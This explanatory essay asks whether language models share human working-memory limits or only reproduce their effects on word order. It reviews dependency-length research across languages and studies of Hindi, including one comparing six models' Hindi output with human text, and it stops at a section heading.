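# Do language models share human memory limits or only reproduce their effects on syntax?

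## What would it mean for a language model to share a human memory limit?

Working memory is the limited store in which people hold recent words and unfinished structure while they understand or produce a sentence. Linguists use its limits to explain why related words tend to stand near each other across languages, and why speakers avoid stacking clauses inside clauses. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and their output shows many of the same patterns. In *Bounded Rationality in Hindi Word Order*, Singh and Ranjan had six models write Hindi. The models tended to place a short phrase directly before the verb, an order that saves Hindi speakers effort.

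The resemblance is puzzling because nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can access every earlier word of its input. Transformers don't start with the human memory limit, but they learn from text written by people who have it. A transformer might develop a limit of its own or only reproduce the effects of the human one, and its output alone is rarely enough to tell which.

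### Working memory and the structure of sentences

A dependency is a grammatical link between a head word and a word that depends on it. In "Bob threw out the trash", "out" depends on "threw", and a reader must combine them to understand the phrasal verb. Dependency length is the number of words separating the two. If a long object comes between them, as in "Bob threw the old trash that had been in the kitchen for days out", the sentence becomes awkward. The usual explanation, which Futrell, Gibson and Levy set out in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, is that a reader who reaches "out" must retrieve "threw" from working memory, and that retrieval becomes harder or less accurate with distance. Controlled experiments support this explanation, since people read the second word of a dependency more slowly as the gap grows, but the evidence from ordinary text is mixed.

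Center embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, puts more strain on memory. "The rat the cat chased ran" has one embedded clause and is manageable. Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, give an example with two: "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." The clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack, but a reader has to hold three nouns in memory before reaching the first verb.

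Psychologists disagree about why this overloads people. Häussler and Bader divide the reader's work into storing the structure built so far and integrating each new word into it. On a capacity account, both tasks draw on one fixed pool of resources, which runs out. On a decay account, stored items fade with time, so the oldest should be the weakest. On an interference account, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for its subject, finds several similar nouns that fit, and sometimes retrieves the wrong one, even if nothing has faded. Häussler and Bader favor interference. Tan, Martin and Van Dyke (2017), in *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence Comprehension*, found that a person's general working-memory capacity predicted how strongly syntactic interference affected their reading, even after controlling for vocabulary. The distinction matters for language models because a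 system in which nothing fades could still suffer from interference.

### Competence and performance

English grammar allows the sentence about the patient and the nurse. Linguists therefore separate competence, what a speaker's grammar allows, from performance, what a person manages in real time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument for this separation, which goes back to Victor Yngve, George Miller and Noam Chomsky in the early 1960s. Nested sentences get harder with each level and easier when the innermost subject is a pronoun, as in "the reporter who everyone that I met trusts". A memory limit can explain this gradual pattern, but a rule against deep nesting cannot, because it would make deeply nested sentences seem simply wrong, like "John ate apple the".

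Ziv and colleagues argue that current models have no comparable division, since there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle center embedding. They also point out that a model gives the likelihood of a sentence, which is different from its correctness. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is incorrect but a common kind of slip, while a doubly embedded sentence is correct but very unlikely. A model could therefore assign a low probability to a nested sentence because of something like a grammatical ban, a memory failure, or the rarity of such sentences in the training text.

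Their point about likelihood is sound. The claim about memory is empirical, and researchers can test it by changing what a model can access.

### Prediction, surprisal and attention

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The trained model gives a probability for every possible continuation. Surprisal turns that probability into a measure of how unexpected a word was:

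surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort a reader spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal.

The standard form of the theory assumes that the reader remembers the preceding words exactly. Futrell and colleagues drop that assumption and compute what they call lossy-context surprisal from an imperfect memory of those words. *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (Hahn, Futrell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. After "the report that the doctor annoyed the patient", another verb must follow, such as "was", whereas the similar "the report by the doctor annoyed the patient" is already a complete sentence. Suppose that a further verb has probability 0.8 in the first case and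 0.1 in the second (invented figures), and that two people with the same knowledge of English read the first wording. For a reader who remembers it perfectly, the verb has a surprisal of 0.32 bits. A reader whose memory leaves both wordings equally likely gives the verb a probability of 0.45, the average of the two, and its surprisal rises to 1.15 bits.

A transformer uses attention to access earlier words. For the current word, the network gives each earlier word a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the earlier words' representations, which are lists of numbers. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel in each layer. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, stress that these representations do not decay over time and that models can access tens of thousands to millions of words.

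However, a transformer that stores every earlier word can still use those words incorrectly. Attention's weighted average can mix the needed word with similar ones, and later layers can fail to use what attention retrieves. If a transformer has a memory limit, it probably arises from these errors.

### Three explanations of one pattern

If a model, like a person, writes short dependencies and gives low probability to deep nesting, one explanation is distribution matching, which means that the model reproduces a pattern in its training text. Training rewards accurate prediction of that text, whatever shaped it, so human memory limits would affect the model only through their influence on what people wrote.

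The memory-limit explanation is that a language model makes errors because its own processing loses or confuses earlier material. On this view, the model would make these errors even if its training text contained no trace of human forgetting.

One explanation is the model's own learning bias: its architecture and training make the pattern easier to learn, whether or not its memory is limited. Any finite sample of text fits infinitely many rules, and every learning system favors some of them. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measured one such bias in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*. They reordered English sentences in reversible ways that kept sentence length and overall unpredictability the same but changed how well the last few words predict the next one. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older design that carries forward a running summary of the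 text) learned the reordered languages less well when nearby words were less informative. Such a bias could favor languages that keep related words together, even if the trained model's memory doesn't fail.

A pattern in a model's output is consistent with all of these explanations. For example, a model with flawless recall would still produce short dependencies if it were trained on text full of them. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when a learning bias strengthens a pattern already in the text.

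The claim that a language model shares a human memory limit concerns its algorithm, in the sense used by the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes Marr's three levels. The computational level is the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level is how a physical system carries them out. Brains and computer chips differ in implementation. Readers and language models both predict upcoming words, so they can agree at the computational level, which is also where surprisal theory belongs, but two systems can give similar probabilities while reaching them by different steps.

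### Evidence that can tell them apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about what researchers will find when they look beyond a model's ordinary output. None of the predictions below can settle the question alone, because more than one cause may contribute.

| Observation | Distribution matching | Own memory limit | Own learning bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material unlike the training text | Pattern fades without evidence for it in the text | Errors appear wherever memory load is high | Pattern appears without examples to copy |
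| Size of the effect | Follows frequencies in the text | Follows how much the model loses or confuses | Follows how much easier the pattern is to learn |
| Growing memory load | Errors grow where heavier load is also rarer | Errors grow even at equal rarity | No growth from the bias alone |
| Altered memory | Relieving interference does little | Relieving interference removes errors | Changes before training matter most |
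| Internals | Earlier material intact and in use | Loss or confusion that causes the errors | Differences arise in the course of learning |

Researchers can test a model on a construction it has not seen by removing that construction from the training text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, took a 100-million-token sample of Wikipedia and broke up noun phrases with several modifiers, leaving one modifier per noun. They then compared phrases such as "two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs". Models of three sizes, trained on the altered text, gave the normal English order the higher probability in 70 to 76 percent of cases. Direct copying cannot explain this result, although the text may still have contained indirect clues. Modifier order is not itself a memory effect, but researchers can use the same method to study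 patterns that might be.

The experiment also shows why the size of an effect matters. People who learn artificial languages typically show their strongest preference when a demonstrative ("this") combines with an adjective. In the models, that combination gave the weakest preference, and demonstratives with numerals gave the strongest. Size matters for agreement errors too. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because the nearby singular noun interferes, and Oh and Linzen report that transformers make such errors much less often. A small effect in the human direction might come from mild interference or from slips in the training text.

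Memory load is hard to test with sentences because deeper nesting is also rarer, so both a memory limit and text statistics predict that nested sentences are hard overall. Hahn and colleagues separate the two explanations by looking at where in the sentence the difficulty occurs. A reader with exact memory should expect the last verb of a nested sentence, since the open clause requires it. Yet people slow down there. In one experiment, they took about 217 milliseconds longer on that verb when the sentence had three noun–verb pairs than when it had two.

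Errors caused by rarity can also look like a capacity limit in tasks that don't involve nesting. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when the answer was 29. The two lists put almost the same load on memory, but 30 is presumably more common in text.

One way around the problem is to use random letters. In the N-back task, a person or model judges whether each letter in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the task to 15 models and scored them by d′, which measures how well responses separate matches from non-matches, with zero meaning chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at one letter back to 0.91 at four and 0.52 at six, although every letter stayed in the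 input. As in people, errors clustered on lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position.

Gong then intervened on the models' internals. Making attention concentrate more on single items raised d′ by a median of only 0.05 at best. Partly erasing the identity of the competing letters raised it by a median of 0.60, with an improvement in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely separated them. The models had the information, but interference kept them from using it in their answers. This is the best evidence so far that language models have a memory limit of their own, and it counts against the view that a change in memory would leave a model's behavior unchanged. However, it comes from letter sequences, and we still need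 evidence that the same limit affects syntax.

Researchers can also impose a memory limit on a model. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) describes how to compute surprisal after deleting part of the preceding text, for example everything except the last two words. If such a cut brings a model's surprisal closer to human reading times, the intact model probably lacked the human limit. Researchers still need to justify their choice of cut. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a forgetting function tuned to reading times cannot then explain them, and that researchers should derive it from independent facts about human memory.

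A model's internals also matter because its final output can hide a resemblance to humans as well as suggest one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took next-word probabilities from the middle layers of large models and found that they often matched human reading data better than the final probabilities did.

Even a real memory limit in a language model may differ from the human one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares how much new associations disrupt old ones with how much old associations block new ones. People in similar experiments usually forget the old associations more readily, whereas the language models kept the early associations and lost the recent ones.

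## Which patterns in the world's languages come from limited memory?

A language model can learn the effects of human memory limits from text only if those limits shaped the text. Linguists have good evidence that in almost every language they have measured, people place related words closer together than chance would. The cause is harder to establish, because limited memory would produce this pattern, but so might grammatical convention, a habit of saying short things first, or an advantage in making words predictable.

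### Dependency locality theory

Dependency locality theory, proposed by the psycholinguist Edward Gibson in 1998, describes two demands that sentences place on a reader's limited working memory. Storage cost is the effort of keeping track of unfinished dependencies, such as a subject whose verb has not yet arrived. Integration cost is the effort of connecting a new word to an earlier one, and it grows with the distance between them. Gibson measured distance by the number of new people, things or events that the intervening words introduce. A pronoun adds little to this distance, which would explain why nested sentences are easier when the innermost subject is "I".

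Controlled reading experiments support the theory. *Dependency locality as an explanatory principle for word order* (Futrell, Levy and Gibson, 2020) describes one in which people read about "the administrator who the nurse supervised". Other versions had "the nurse from the clinic" or "the nurse who was from the clinic", which moved "supervised" further from "administrator". The longer the gap, the more slowly people read the verb and the words just after it. Gibson used the same memory demands to explain why double center embedding overwhelms readers, who may not notice when such a sentence is missing a verb.

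If long dependencies are hard to process, this difficulty should also affect word order. Where a grammar allows several orders, speakers should tend to choose the one with the shortest dependencies. Over time, grammars should also develop rules that keep dependencies short.

### Measuring dependency length

Most studies of word order measure distance in words, which are easier to count than new people or events and give similar results. Neighboring words are at distance 1, words with one word between them are at distance 2, and so on. The dependency length of a sentence is the sum of the distances over all its links.

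Moving "out" to the end of "John threw out the trash sitting in the kitchen" raises the total length of the sentence's eight links from 11 to 16. "Threw" is the head of "John", "out" and "trash". "Trash" is the head of its article and of "sitting", "sitting" is the head of "in", "in" is the head of "kitchen", and "kitchen" is the head of its article. In "John threw the trash sitting in the kitchen out", the link from "threw" to "trash" shrinks from 3 to 2, but the link from "threw" to "out" grows from 1 to 7. The other six links keep their lengths, which add up to 7.

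With a short object, the same change barely affects the total, which is 6 for "John threw out the trash" and 7 for "John threw the trash out." English speakers' preferences fit this pattern. They typically find the two short versions equally natural, but they prefer "out" next to the verb when the object is long.

The totals depend on the grammatical analysis. Some researchers treat "kitchen" as the head of "in", which raises the totals for the long sentences to 13 and 18 but leaves the difference between them at 5.

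### What counts as chance

A total of 11 means little until we know what to expect if nothing kept related words together. The simplest baseline shuffles all the words and leaves the links between them unchanged. Two randomly chosen positions in a sentence of n words are on average (n+1)/3 apart, and the sentence has n−1 links, so the expected total is:

(n−1) × (n+1)/3 = (n²−1)/3

For nine words this comes to about 26.7, far above both versions of the sentence about the trash.

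However, a full shuffle is a weak baseline because it scatters the words of every phrase across the sentence, whereas most languages keep phrases together most of the time. They might do so for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, a computer can analyze sentences faster if phrases never interleave, and the same might be true of people.

Researchers therefore often use a stricter baseline that keeps phrases intact. They start with the main verb, put it and the phrases that depend on it in a random order, and then do the same inside each phrase. Alemany-Puig and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2021), in *Linear-time calculation of the expected sum of edge lengths*, derived an exact formula for the average total:

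expected total = (1/6) × (−1 + Σ n_v(2d_v + 1))

The sum runs over every word v. Here d_v is the number of words that depend directly on v, and n_v is the number of words in the phrase that v heads, including v. In the example, "threw" heads all nine words and has three direct dependents, so it contributes 9 × 7 = 63. "Trash" heads six words and has two direct dependents, so it contributes 6 × 5 = 30. The contributions of all nine words add up to 124, which gives an expected total of 20.5. The normal English order has a much shorter total of 11, and even the awkward order, at 16, is below the expected total.

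### Dependency length across languages

Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) ran the best-known test with this baseline in *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*. They used texts from ten language families, mostly newspapers, novels and blogs, in which people had marked or corrected the dependencies by hand. For each sentence, they generated 100 random orders that kept phrases intact. In all 37 languages, dependency length grew more slowly with sentence length in the real sentences than in the shuffled ones. In English sentences of 12 words, total dependency length averaged 20.7, against 28.4 when shuffled. The gap was larger in Arabic (16.4 against 26.4) and small in Latin (26.5 against 28.2), but the Latin texts included a lot of poetry, where meter affects word order.

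A full shuffle of 12 words would average 47.7. About 19 of the 27 points that separate English from a full shuffle therefore come from keeping phrases intact, and only about 8 come from how words and phrases are ordered beyond that. How much of the effect we credit to memory depends on whether memory is also why phrases stay intact.

Liu, Xu and Liang (2015), in *Dependency length minimization*, argued that a baseline with intact phrases hides part of what needs explaining, and that researchers should report both kinds of baseline. They also objected that the study's texts mixed genres, which can affect dependency length, and that Futrell and colleagues had overlooked Liu's earlier study of 20 languages. In their *Response to Liu, Xu, and Liang* (2015), Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson acknowledged the omission but defended their baselines because these focus on word order. Liu had compared real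 sentences with randomly generated dependency structures, which can't show whether people arrange words efficiently or just choose to say things with simpler structures.

The 2020 study by Futrell and colleagues covered 53 languages and answered part of the criticism by using six baselines, some of which kept phrases intact. One of these also gave each type of dependent a fixed place, such as putting every subject before its verb. In every language, real dependency length grew more slowly than in any baseline. In sentence-by-sentence comparisons, most sentences had shorter dependencies than the average full shuffle in all 53 languages. Compared with the baseline that had intact phrases and fixed places, a significant majority had shorter dependencies in 49 languages, all except Latin, Ancient Greek, Uyghur and Northern Kurdish.

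Another way to judge a language is to ask how close it comes to the shortest possible order. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *The optimality of syntactic dependency distances*, scored sentences with this formula:

Ω = (average for a full shuffle − actual total) / (average for a full shuffle − minimum total)

A score of 1 means no order has a shorter total, and a score of 0 means the total is the same as that of the average random order. The nine-word sentence about the trash has a minimum total of 10. Its normal order scores 0.94, and the version with "out" at the end scores 0.64. The normal order has a total of 11 because English requires "the" between "in" and "kitchen".

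Half of the 93 languages that Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues studied scored 0.7 or more, and a few showed no significant reduction in dependency length. Longer sentences tended to score higher, while sentences of three or four words sometimes had longer dependencies than chance. A memory explanation predicts this difference, because a reader can easily hold three or four words in memory, so other influences can have more effect on word order.

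### Weaker effects in verb-final languages

Short dependencies are less common in languages where heads tend to follow their dependents, including verb-final languages such as Hindi and Turkish. The table gives figures from Futrell and colleagues' 2020 study for 20-word sentences.

| Language | Links in which the head comes last | Average length of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10% | 1.93 |
| Indonesian | 24% | 1.94 |
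| Italian | 38% | 1.88 |
| English | 46% | 2.10 |
| German | 50% | 2.81 |
| Mandarin | 66% | 2.98 |
| Hindi | 76% | 2.57 |
| Turkish | 78% | 2.61 |
| Japanese | 81% | 2.26 |
| Korean | 88% | 2.84 |

Japanese looks like an exception and differs from Korean partly because its annotators split complex words into small pieces, which added many short links. Removing function words narrows the gap between the two languages.

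In 2015, Futrell and colleagues noticed this relationship but did not test it, and Liu and colleagues doubted it. Liu and colleagues pointed out that Mandarin had the longest dependencies of any language measured at the time, even though its verbs normally come before their objects. The 2020 study tested the relationship and found a significant correlation at each sentence length. This correlation is a problem for a simple memory account, because speakers of Hindi and Korean presumably have the same working memory as speakers of Italian.

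### Grammar or choice

A speaker may produce a short dependency because the grammar requires it or because it was the easiest of several options. To separate these causes, Futrell and colleagues built statistical models of how each language orders a head and its direct dependents. From the words of "From the AP comes this story", such a model can also produce "This story comes from the AP". The models' orders had shorter dependencies than random orders that kept phrases intact, which suggests that grammars favor short dependencies. The real sentences had even shorter dependencies, which suggests that people also choose short orders when the grammar leaves them a choice.

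The evidence for choice is less secure than the evidence for grammar. The models leave out any rule that involves more than a head and its direct dependents, so some of what looks like choice may be grammar. English speakers also rated the best models' sentences 3.8 out of 5 for acceptability and the originals 4.8, so some of the alternatives were not realistic options.

*The Grammar Does the Work* (Gerdes, 2026) divides the links between words into two kinds. Function-word links connect words such as articles and auxiliaries to the words they accompany, and lexical links connect words such as subjects and objects to their verbs. Across 122 languages, function-word links averaged 1.71 words in length and lexical links averaged 2.87. Function-word links were shorter in every language and varied much less. The difference between languages came mostly from lexical links. For example, subjects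 averaged 1.8 words from their verbs in Finnish and more than 6 in Hindi. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, produced the paper's idea, code and text, and Gerdes checked them.

Gerdes concludes that grammar keeps function words close, while the pressure of processing sentences keeps lexical links short. The claim about function words is convincing, with some exceptions. In Hindi, for example, words that introduce a subordinate clause stand more than six words from its verb on average. The claim about lexical links goes beyond the evidence. These links were 54 percent shorter than in a full shuffle, but keeping phrases intact alone cuts total length by 40 percent in 12-word English sentences. Grammar also fixes the order of many lexical links, such as an English subject and its verb. The 2020 study by Futrell and colleagues supports the claim better, because they removed all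 function words and still found shorter dependencies than in the stricter baselines in every language.

### What the intervening words do to memory

Measuring dependency length in words gives all intervening words equal weight, although Gibson's theory does not. Aggarwal (2025), in *Cross-Linguistic Analysis of Memory Load in Sentence Comprehension*, counted only the heads between two linked words, using 500 sentences from each of 23 languages. This count predicted "memory load" better than dependency length did. But Aggarwal calculated memory load from the sentences' own grammatical labels, partly by counting how often labels repeat, and collected no data from human readers. Longer and more complex sentences will repeat more labels regardless of how memory works, so the result is weak evidence about people.

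In *Strategic resource allocation in memory encoding*, Xu and Futrell (2026) made a more specific proposal and tested part of it on readers. They assume that memory is limited and that people can divide it unevenly. A reader who half-forgets a predictable word can guess it from context, but a surprising word is hard to recover, so the best strategy is to store surprising words more precisely. If people do this, a dependency that begins with a surprising word should be able to stretch further before readers struggle with it.

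Xu and Futrell first looked for this effect in texts from ten languages, using language models to estimate how surprising each word was. In English, German, Danish, Italian, Spanish and Russian, dependencies that began with a more surprising word were longer, as predicted. In Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish, they were shorter. In the six languages that fit the prediction, the effect was clearest between subjects and verbs, and it did not appear between verbs and objects when the researchers measured length in words. The effect could also arise without memory limits, because a writer who introduces an unexpected character may need more words to describe them, and those words often fall between the subject and the verb.

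Their reading data are harder to explain this way. They analyzed reading times from 181 English speakers who read ten stories one word at a time. Reading slowed as dependencies got longer, but it slowed less when the earlier word had been surprising. Again, this held for subjects but not for objects, and it was less reliable in a separate set of eye-tracking data. The results suggest that memory affects how English speakers handle the distance between dependent words, but they do not support a single memory strategy that shapes word order everywhere.

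### Experiments with invented languages

Researchers can't establish from texts what caused a language to have short dependencies, because they can't rerun its history. But they can teach people a small invented language and see how the learners change it. Maryia Fedzechkina and colleagues ran several such experiments. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) report in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* that learners changed the languages to make dependencies shorter, whatever order their native language favored. In languages with the head at the end, they came to place long phrases before short ones, the reverse of the usual English preference.

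This is the best causal evidence that people bring a preference for short dependencies to a language, rather than only copying that preference from it. The learners departed from the examples they were given, in a direction their native grammar can't explain.

The experiments provide less evidence about where the preference comes from. Limited working memory is a plausible source, but learners may also find it easier to work out which words belong together when those words are close. Zhang and colleagues mention that learners might instead group words with related meanings without working out the grammatical links. A direct test of the memory explanation would be to give some learners an extra memory task and check whether their preference for short dependencies becomes stronger.

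### Rival explanations

Processing effort could favor short dependencies for reasons other than limited memory. The linguist John Hawkins proposed that short dependencies save time because a reader who searches outward from a word finds its head sooner. This predicts nearly the same word orders as a memory limit, and Futrell and colleagues deliberately take no position on which explanation is right. The other competing explanations make more distinctive predictions.

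People might say short phrases first, perhaps because short phrases are easier to plan or tend to refer to things already under discussion. In English, this habit gives the same result as minimizing dependency length. Suppose a verb is followed by three phrases of one, two and three words, each beginning with its own head. If the phrases run from shortest to longest, their heads are 1, 2 and 4 words from the verb, a total of 7. In the reverse order, they are 1, 4 and 6 words away, a total of 11.

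If the verb comes last and each phrase ends with its head, the figures reverse, so long-before-short gives 7 and short-before-long gives 11. Here the two explanations predict different orders, and the evidence favors short dependencies. Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases first, as did learners of invented head-final languages. The Hindi preference for a short phrase directly before the verb also fits this explanation. A short-before-long habit therefore can't explain the general pattern, but it could explain why the pattern is weaker in verb-final languages, where the habit would work against short dependencies instead of favoring them as it does in English.

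More words before a verb give the reader more clues about which verb is coming, so surprisal theory predicts that the verb will be easier to read. Dependency locality theory predicts that it will be harder. In verb-final languages, people do sometimes read the final verb faster when more words precede it. Xu and Futrell found a similar speedup for links between verbs and objects in English.

Predictability could therefore explain why verb-final languages tolerate long dependencies. It does not explain why dependencies are short in general, since a reader with perfect memory could use a clue equally well from any distance. Case endings are another possible reason, because they mark which noun is the subject and which is the object, and this may help a reader connect a distant noun to its verb more reliably.

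**A trade-off between memory and surprisal.** This explanation combines the two ideas. A reader who remembers more of a sentence can predict the next word better, but remembering takes effort. A language can reduce that effort by placing the most useful clues close to the word they help predict, where the reader is least likely to have forgotten them. Any two words that help predict each other should then stay close, even if they aren't grammatically linked. Linked words usually predict each other, so short dependencies are a special case.

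The trade-off explains facts that dependency length does not. When a noun has several adjectives, they all depend on the noun, so dependency length does not predict which adjective should come nearest. Futrell has shown that how strongly the words predict each other accounts well for the actual order. Among linked words in general, the pairs that predict each other most strongly tend to be closest. But the trade-off does not yet explain the differences between verb-final and other languages.

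I expect this to be the strongest of the alternatives because it covers more of the data, and it still gives memory a central role. But the pattern it describes does not require anyone to forget anything. Sequences in which nearby words predict each other are simpler in a mathematical sense, because predicting them takes less information about the past. A learner might favor them for their simplicity alone. Someya and colleagues found that such languages are also easier for transformers to learn, even though transformers can look back at every word.

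Speakers usually follow grammatical rules they learned as children. An English speaker puts "the" before "kitchen" because English works that way, whether or not memory is under strain. Convention largely explains why function words appear close to the words they relate to. It also explains why Italian and Korean speakers, who have similar memories, produce dependencies of different lengths.

It does not explain why so many grammars have rules with this effect. Real dependencies are shorter than they would be if grammars were merely consistent, with heads always first or always last, so the suggestion that consistent grammars are easier to learn does not fully explain them. Grammars also break consistency where this shortens dependencies. Spanish heads usually come first, for example, but Spanish articles come before their nouns. When a noun has several dependents, putting a short one on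 the opposite side keeps the others closer to the noun. The invented-language experiments suggest that such rules could arise as small preferences in each generation of learners gradually become part of the grammar.

If that is how the rules arose, a language model can acquire most of the human pattern by learning ordinary grammar. Sentences where the grammar allows several orders are more informative, because the model must match a preference that depends on phrase length.

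## Do language models order words the way people do?

Hindi is good for testing this because its case markers show who did what, so a writer can rearrange the phrases before the verb without changing the basic meaning. Unlike English, Hindi also lets researchers distinguish the habit of saying short phrases first from the preference for short dependencies, because its verb comes last.

Language models that write Hindi tend to put a short phrase directly before the verb, as people do, and most do so more consistently. People also tend, though less strongly, to keep dependencies short in the rest of the sentence, but the models don't seem to.

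### The least-effort account

A writer with five phrases to place before a Hindi verb can arrange them in 120 ways. In *A bounded rationality account of dependency length minimization in Hindi*, Ranjan and von der Malsburg (2023) propose that people put a short phrase, ideally the shortest, next to the verb and leave the others as they are, rather than looking for the order with the shortest total dependency length. The idea draws on Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and memory settle for a solution that is good enough.

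The shortcut works because the last phrase separates the verb from every earlier phrase. Singh and Ranjan give an example that means "The prisoners dropped the weapons snatched from the constables right there." In the Hindi sentence, three phrases come before the verb: "the prisoners" (two words, counting the case marker), "the weapons snatched from the constables" (four words) and "there" (one word). The table gives the total distance from the verb to the heads of the three phrases for each possible order.

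| Order before the verb | Words in the last phrase | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| weapons, prisoners, there | 1 | 8 |
| weapons, there, prisoners | 2 | 9 |
| prisoners, weapons, there (original) | 1 | 10 |
| there, weapons, prisoners | 2 | 12 |
| prisoners, there, weapons | 4 | 13 |
| there, prisoners, weapons | 4 | 14 |

The six orders have an average total length of 11, and the two with "there" next to the verb average 9. The original sentence follows the shortcut, but two other orders have shorter totals.

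Sorting the phrases from longest to shortest always gives the minimum, so Ranjan and von der Malsburg are not quite right that people need a shortcut because there are too many orders to search. But sorting requires a speaker to plan every phrase before saying the first one, whereas the shortcut only requires holding back a short phrase.

To test the account, they took 7,586 sentences from Hindi newspapers and shuffled the phrases that come before the verb, making up to 99 variants of each sentence. In sentences with three or more such phrases, the actual total length was close to what the shortcut would produce. Sentences with only two did not fit, perhaps because they put so little strain on memory.

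They then paired each original sentence with its variants and used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which was the original from a single measurement. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from total dependency length were correct for 62.69 percent of pairs, and predictions from the length of the last phrase alone were correct for a higher share, 69.62 percent.

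This test treats the original order as the one people prefer, and they usually do prefer it. Ranjan and van Schijndel (2024), in *Does Dependency Locality Predict Non-canonical Word Order in Hindi?*, showed 44 native speakers a preceding sentence and asked them to choose between an original and a variant. Across 164 pairs, speakers chose the original 85.63 percent of the time.

### Other verb-final languages

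The evidence is weaker outside Hindi. *Work Smarter...Not Harder! Efficient Minimization of Dependency Length in SOV Languages* (Ranjan and von der Malsburg, 2024) repeated the test in seven verb-final languages, with a larger Hindi sample. The table shows how often each measurement identified the original sentence.

| Language | Total dependency length | Length of last phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | 69.0% | 74.6% |
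| Hindi | 63.4% | 69.5% |
| Turkish | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| Korean | 55.1% | 56.9% |
| Latin | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Japanese | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| Basque | 61.7% | 55.1% |

The last phrase is clearly the better predictor in Persian and Hindi. Its advantage is only about two points in Turkish and Korean, and total length is a much better predictor in Basque. Neither measurement predicts word order well in Latin, where many sentences open with a one-word conjunction such as "et" that can't grammatically be moved next to the verb. Ranjan and von der Malsburg present the shortcut as a general strategy in verb-final languages, but their results support it strongly in only two of the seven.

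Even in Hindi, a short phrase can end up next to the verb for reasons unrelated to effort. In one of their examples, which means "The mother gave the crying child a candy while going to market", the phrase next to the verb is the single word "toffee". It is the direct object, and Hindi's basic subject-object-verb order already favors that position.

Predictability is another possible reason. Ranjan and van Schijndel studied Hindi sentences in which an object comes before the subject, a less common order. Dependency length helped identify the original sentences when the direct object came first, but not when the indirect object did. Surprisal had a larger effect in both cases. *Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (2022) also describes predictability as one of the strongest influences on word order in Hindi and English.

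Surprisal estimated from text reflects what people usually write, so it doesn't explain why they write that way. But it shows how a language model could learn to write the same way. A model that learned which phrases usually precede a Hindi verb would put many short phrases there, even if it had no need to save effort.

### Six models writing Hindi

Singh and Ranjan (2026) applied the same test to text from ChatGPT-5.5 and five smaller models. They asked for Hindi paragraphs on more than 50 topics and wrote the instructions in English so the models could not copy Hindi word order from the prompt. An automatic parser identified the dependencies. The researchers then shuffled the phrases before each verb, kept the grammatical variants, and measured total dependency length and the length of the last phrase.

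The comparison data were transcripts of casual conversation, news broadcasts and monologues. The table also includes the Hindi newspaper results from Ranjan and von der Malsburg's 2024 paper. The coefficients come from a regression that includes both measurements.

| Text | Accuracy, total length | Accuracy, last phrase | Coefficient, total length | Coefficient, last phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
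| Casual conversation | 59.16% | 63.07% | −0.19 | −0.60 |
| News broadcasts | 60.49% | 62.06% | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Monologues | 42.84% | 46.58% | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Newspapers | 63.39% | 69.49% | −0.18 | −1.02 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 64.39% | 70.68% | 0.03 | −1.34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65.19% | 76.11% | 0.16 | −2.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.16% | 76.21% | 0.20 | −2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.90% | 77.71% | 0.33 | −2.27 |
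| Qwen-3-32B | 59.85% | 70.80% | 0.31 | −1.59 |
| Sarvam-30B | 58.79% | 73.77% | 0.62 | −2.15 |

The last phrase predicted word order better than total length did for all six models, as it did for people. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was almost 14 points, compared with 4 points in casual conversation.

Much of the difference between models and speech arises because the models were writing, not talking. The prompt asked for text like articles or news reports, so newspapers are the better comparison. The gap was 7 points in the 2023 newspaper study and is 6 points for ChatGPT-5.5, which also has nearly the same accuracies as the newspapers. The smaller models rely on the last phrase more heavily than newspaper writers do.

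The smaller gap for ChatGPT-5.5 could be due to simpler sentences, so it doesn't show that the model has the most human-like sense of word order. Its sentences had about 8 variants each, compared with 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that they had fewer phrases before the verb. Ranjan and von der Malsburg found that people follow the shortcut more closely as the number of phrases grows.

### The sign of the total-length coefficient

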